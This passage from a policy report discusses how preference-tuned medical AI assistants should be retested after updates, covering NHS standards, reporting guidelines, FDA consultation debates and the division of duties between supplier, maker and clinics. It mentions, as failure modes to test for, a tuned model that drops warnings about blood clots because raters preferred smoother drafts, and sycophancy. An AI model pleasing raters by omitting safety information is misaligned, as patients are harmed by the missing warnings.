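The National Health Service in England has safety standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organizations that use the software. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety officer, a clinician who must approve the safety case. If the clinics were in England, they could log "the tuned version stops mentioning blood clots" as a hazard, with a test and a limit. The safety officer's role would be close to that of the named person a gate needs. As elsewhere, the organization sets its own limit for acceptable risk.

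### Reporting guidelines and accreditation

Several guidelines list what a published study of medical AI should include. TRIPOD-LLM is the most relevant because it explicitly covers preference tuning.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | What readers would learn about a tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of language models in healthcare | How the developer tuned it, for example with DPO, and towards what goals |
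| CHART (2025) | Chatbots that give health advice | Which version the researchers tested, with which prompts, and how they graded the answers |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use of decision support with real patients | Whether the system changed during the study, how people used it and what went wrong |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trials of AI | Which version the trial used, how people worked with it and what errors it made |

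A reporting guideline cannot set a pass mark because it applies equally to good and bad results. A paper could follow every item in TRIPOD-LLM and still describe a model that should not be released, such as one whose share of correct diagnoses had more than halved after tuning. The guidelines also do not bind a developer who publishes nothing, and journals normally apply them after the experiment is over.

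Reporting standards are still useful to a gate. Without the name of the checkpoint and the tuning method, nobody can tell whether two studies tested the same model. If developers also reported the goals of tuning, a hospital could see that a new version was tuned on users' ratings and test it for sycophancy first.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI also published guidance for hospitals, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, assess risk and bias, monitor the quality of AI tools and report safety incidents. A hospital could follow the guidance by checking its assistant after every update, and the clinics could cite it to justify the staff time these checks take. But the guidance is voluntary and includes no limit on the number of serious errors.

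### Evidence before or after release

The sharpest dispute in the FDA's consultation is about timing. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as asking whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and may bankrupt a company before it earns any revenue. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

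Some are less keen to move the work to after release. When the FDA earlier consulted on how AI devices perform in use, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association, quoted by 24x7 Magazine, asked that monitoring not be "overly burdensome" and warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for it. Lenz adds that the FDA has accepted a similar trade in its guidance for other devices but has seldom made it in practice.

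The case for waiting until after release is much stronger for measuring patient outcomes, which requires long trials, than for counting graded errors, which takes weeks with the paired offline test. The expense of outcome trials is therefore no reason to skip the offline test before releasing an update.

Relying on monitoring alone could harm patients. Suppose a supplier retunes its hosted model without notice and the rate of serious errors in the clinics' drafts rises from 5% to 10%. If physicians grade 5% of the drafts under the withdrawal rule described earlier, they have about a 79% chance of noticing within four weeks. By then the clinics have received 4,000 drafts, of which about 200 contain serious errors that the old version would not have made. Even if clinicians catch nine in ten of these, 20 reach patients. In the staged release, only 200 drafts came from the new version, so the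 same decline would have added about 10 serious errors to the drafts.

### Who has to retest?

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, gave this view some support in 2024. He told a panel that he did not believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, MedTech Dive reports.

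Califf's remark may be too pessimistic about smaller tasks. A group of clinics could grade a few hundred drafts, even if it could not run the full 4,200-message test. But his remark suggests that if a rule left all testing to hospitals, the testing often would not get done.

Calling for "developers" to do the work also leaves a gap, because a medical product may have two. The language model's supplier can compare the checkpoints before and after tuning but may not know that anyone uses the model to answer patients. The product's maker knows its purpose but may never see the earlier checkpoint. Only the clinics have their own patients' messages and can see how their staff use the drafts.

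A contract could divide the work along those lines. The supplier would announce each change, publish its health scores from before and after, and keep the old version running. The maker would run the full gate on the finished product and could refuse the update. The clinics would check a local sample and report any harm. Device law already makes the maker answerable for its product, so giving it the final decision would fit existing law. For an assistant outside device law, the clinics would have to negotiate these terms themselves, and a small group may have little influence over a large supplier.

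Responsibility is less clear when clinicians supply the preferences. If the model stops mentioning clots because tired clinicians picked smoother drafts, the clinics are partly at fault, though they never saw the training process. The company that tuned the model should still have to test for this, since it chose to use the clinicians' votes as a reward.

### Who sets the limits?

The FDA asks whether independent organizations could run the benchmarks, keep the test data or supply expert graders. Innolitics favors a common exam, which would let reviewers compare products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the methods, and wants tests tied to specific tasks rather than to a general claim of "competency". Asking for task-specific tests is reasonable because a high average score can hide missed emergencies. But the Chamber represents companies that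 would have to pass the tests, which is a good reason not to let those companies set the limits alone.

Doctors' organizations have tended to stress patient outcomes. In 2019 the American Medical Association told the FDA that these should be a "foundational requirement" in developing such software (Robeznieks, *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*). In its newer statement on generative AI, the AMA calls for oversight that is based on risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The Chamber could agree with most of that, but the two groups are likely to disagree when someone has to quantify the risk.

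*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways. AdvaMed has also asked the FDA to make fuller use of change control plans, according to 24x7 Magazine's *AdvaMed unveils AI policy roadmap to guide medtech regulation and innovation*. That request could suit both sides if the plans contain demanding tests.

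A single national limit for every assistant would be hard to justify, because an extra serious error per thousand drafts is more dangerous where replies go straight to patients than where a careful clinician reads each one. A standards body could still require every maker to test tuned versions against their predecessors, count missed emergencies separately and set the margin before seeing the results. The FDA could then approve the margin for each product, as it already can within a change control plan. The standards body would have to keep some of its test cases secret and replace them regularly, because public benchmarks can leak into training data, as the FDA warns in its paper.
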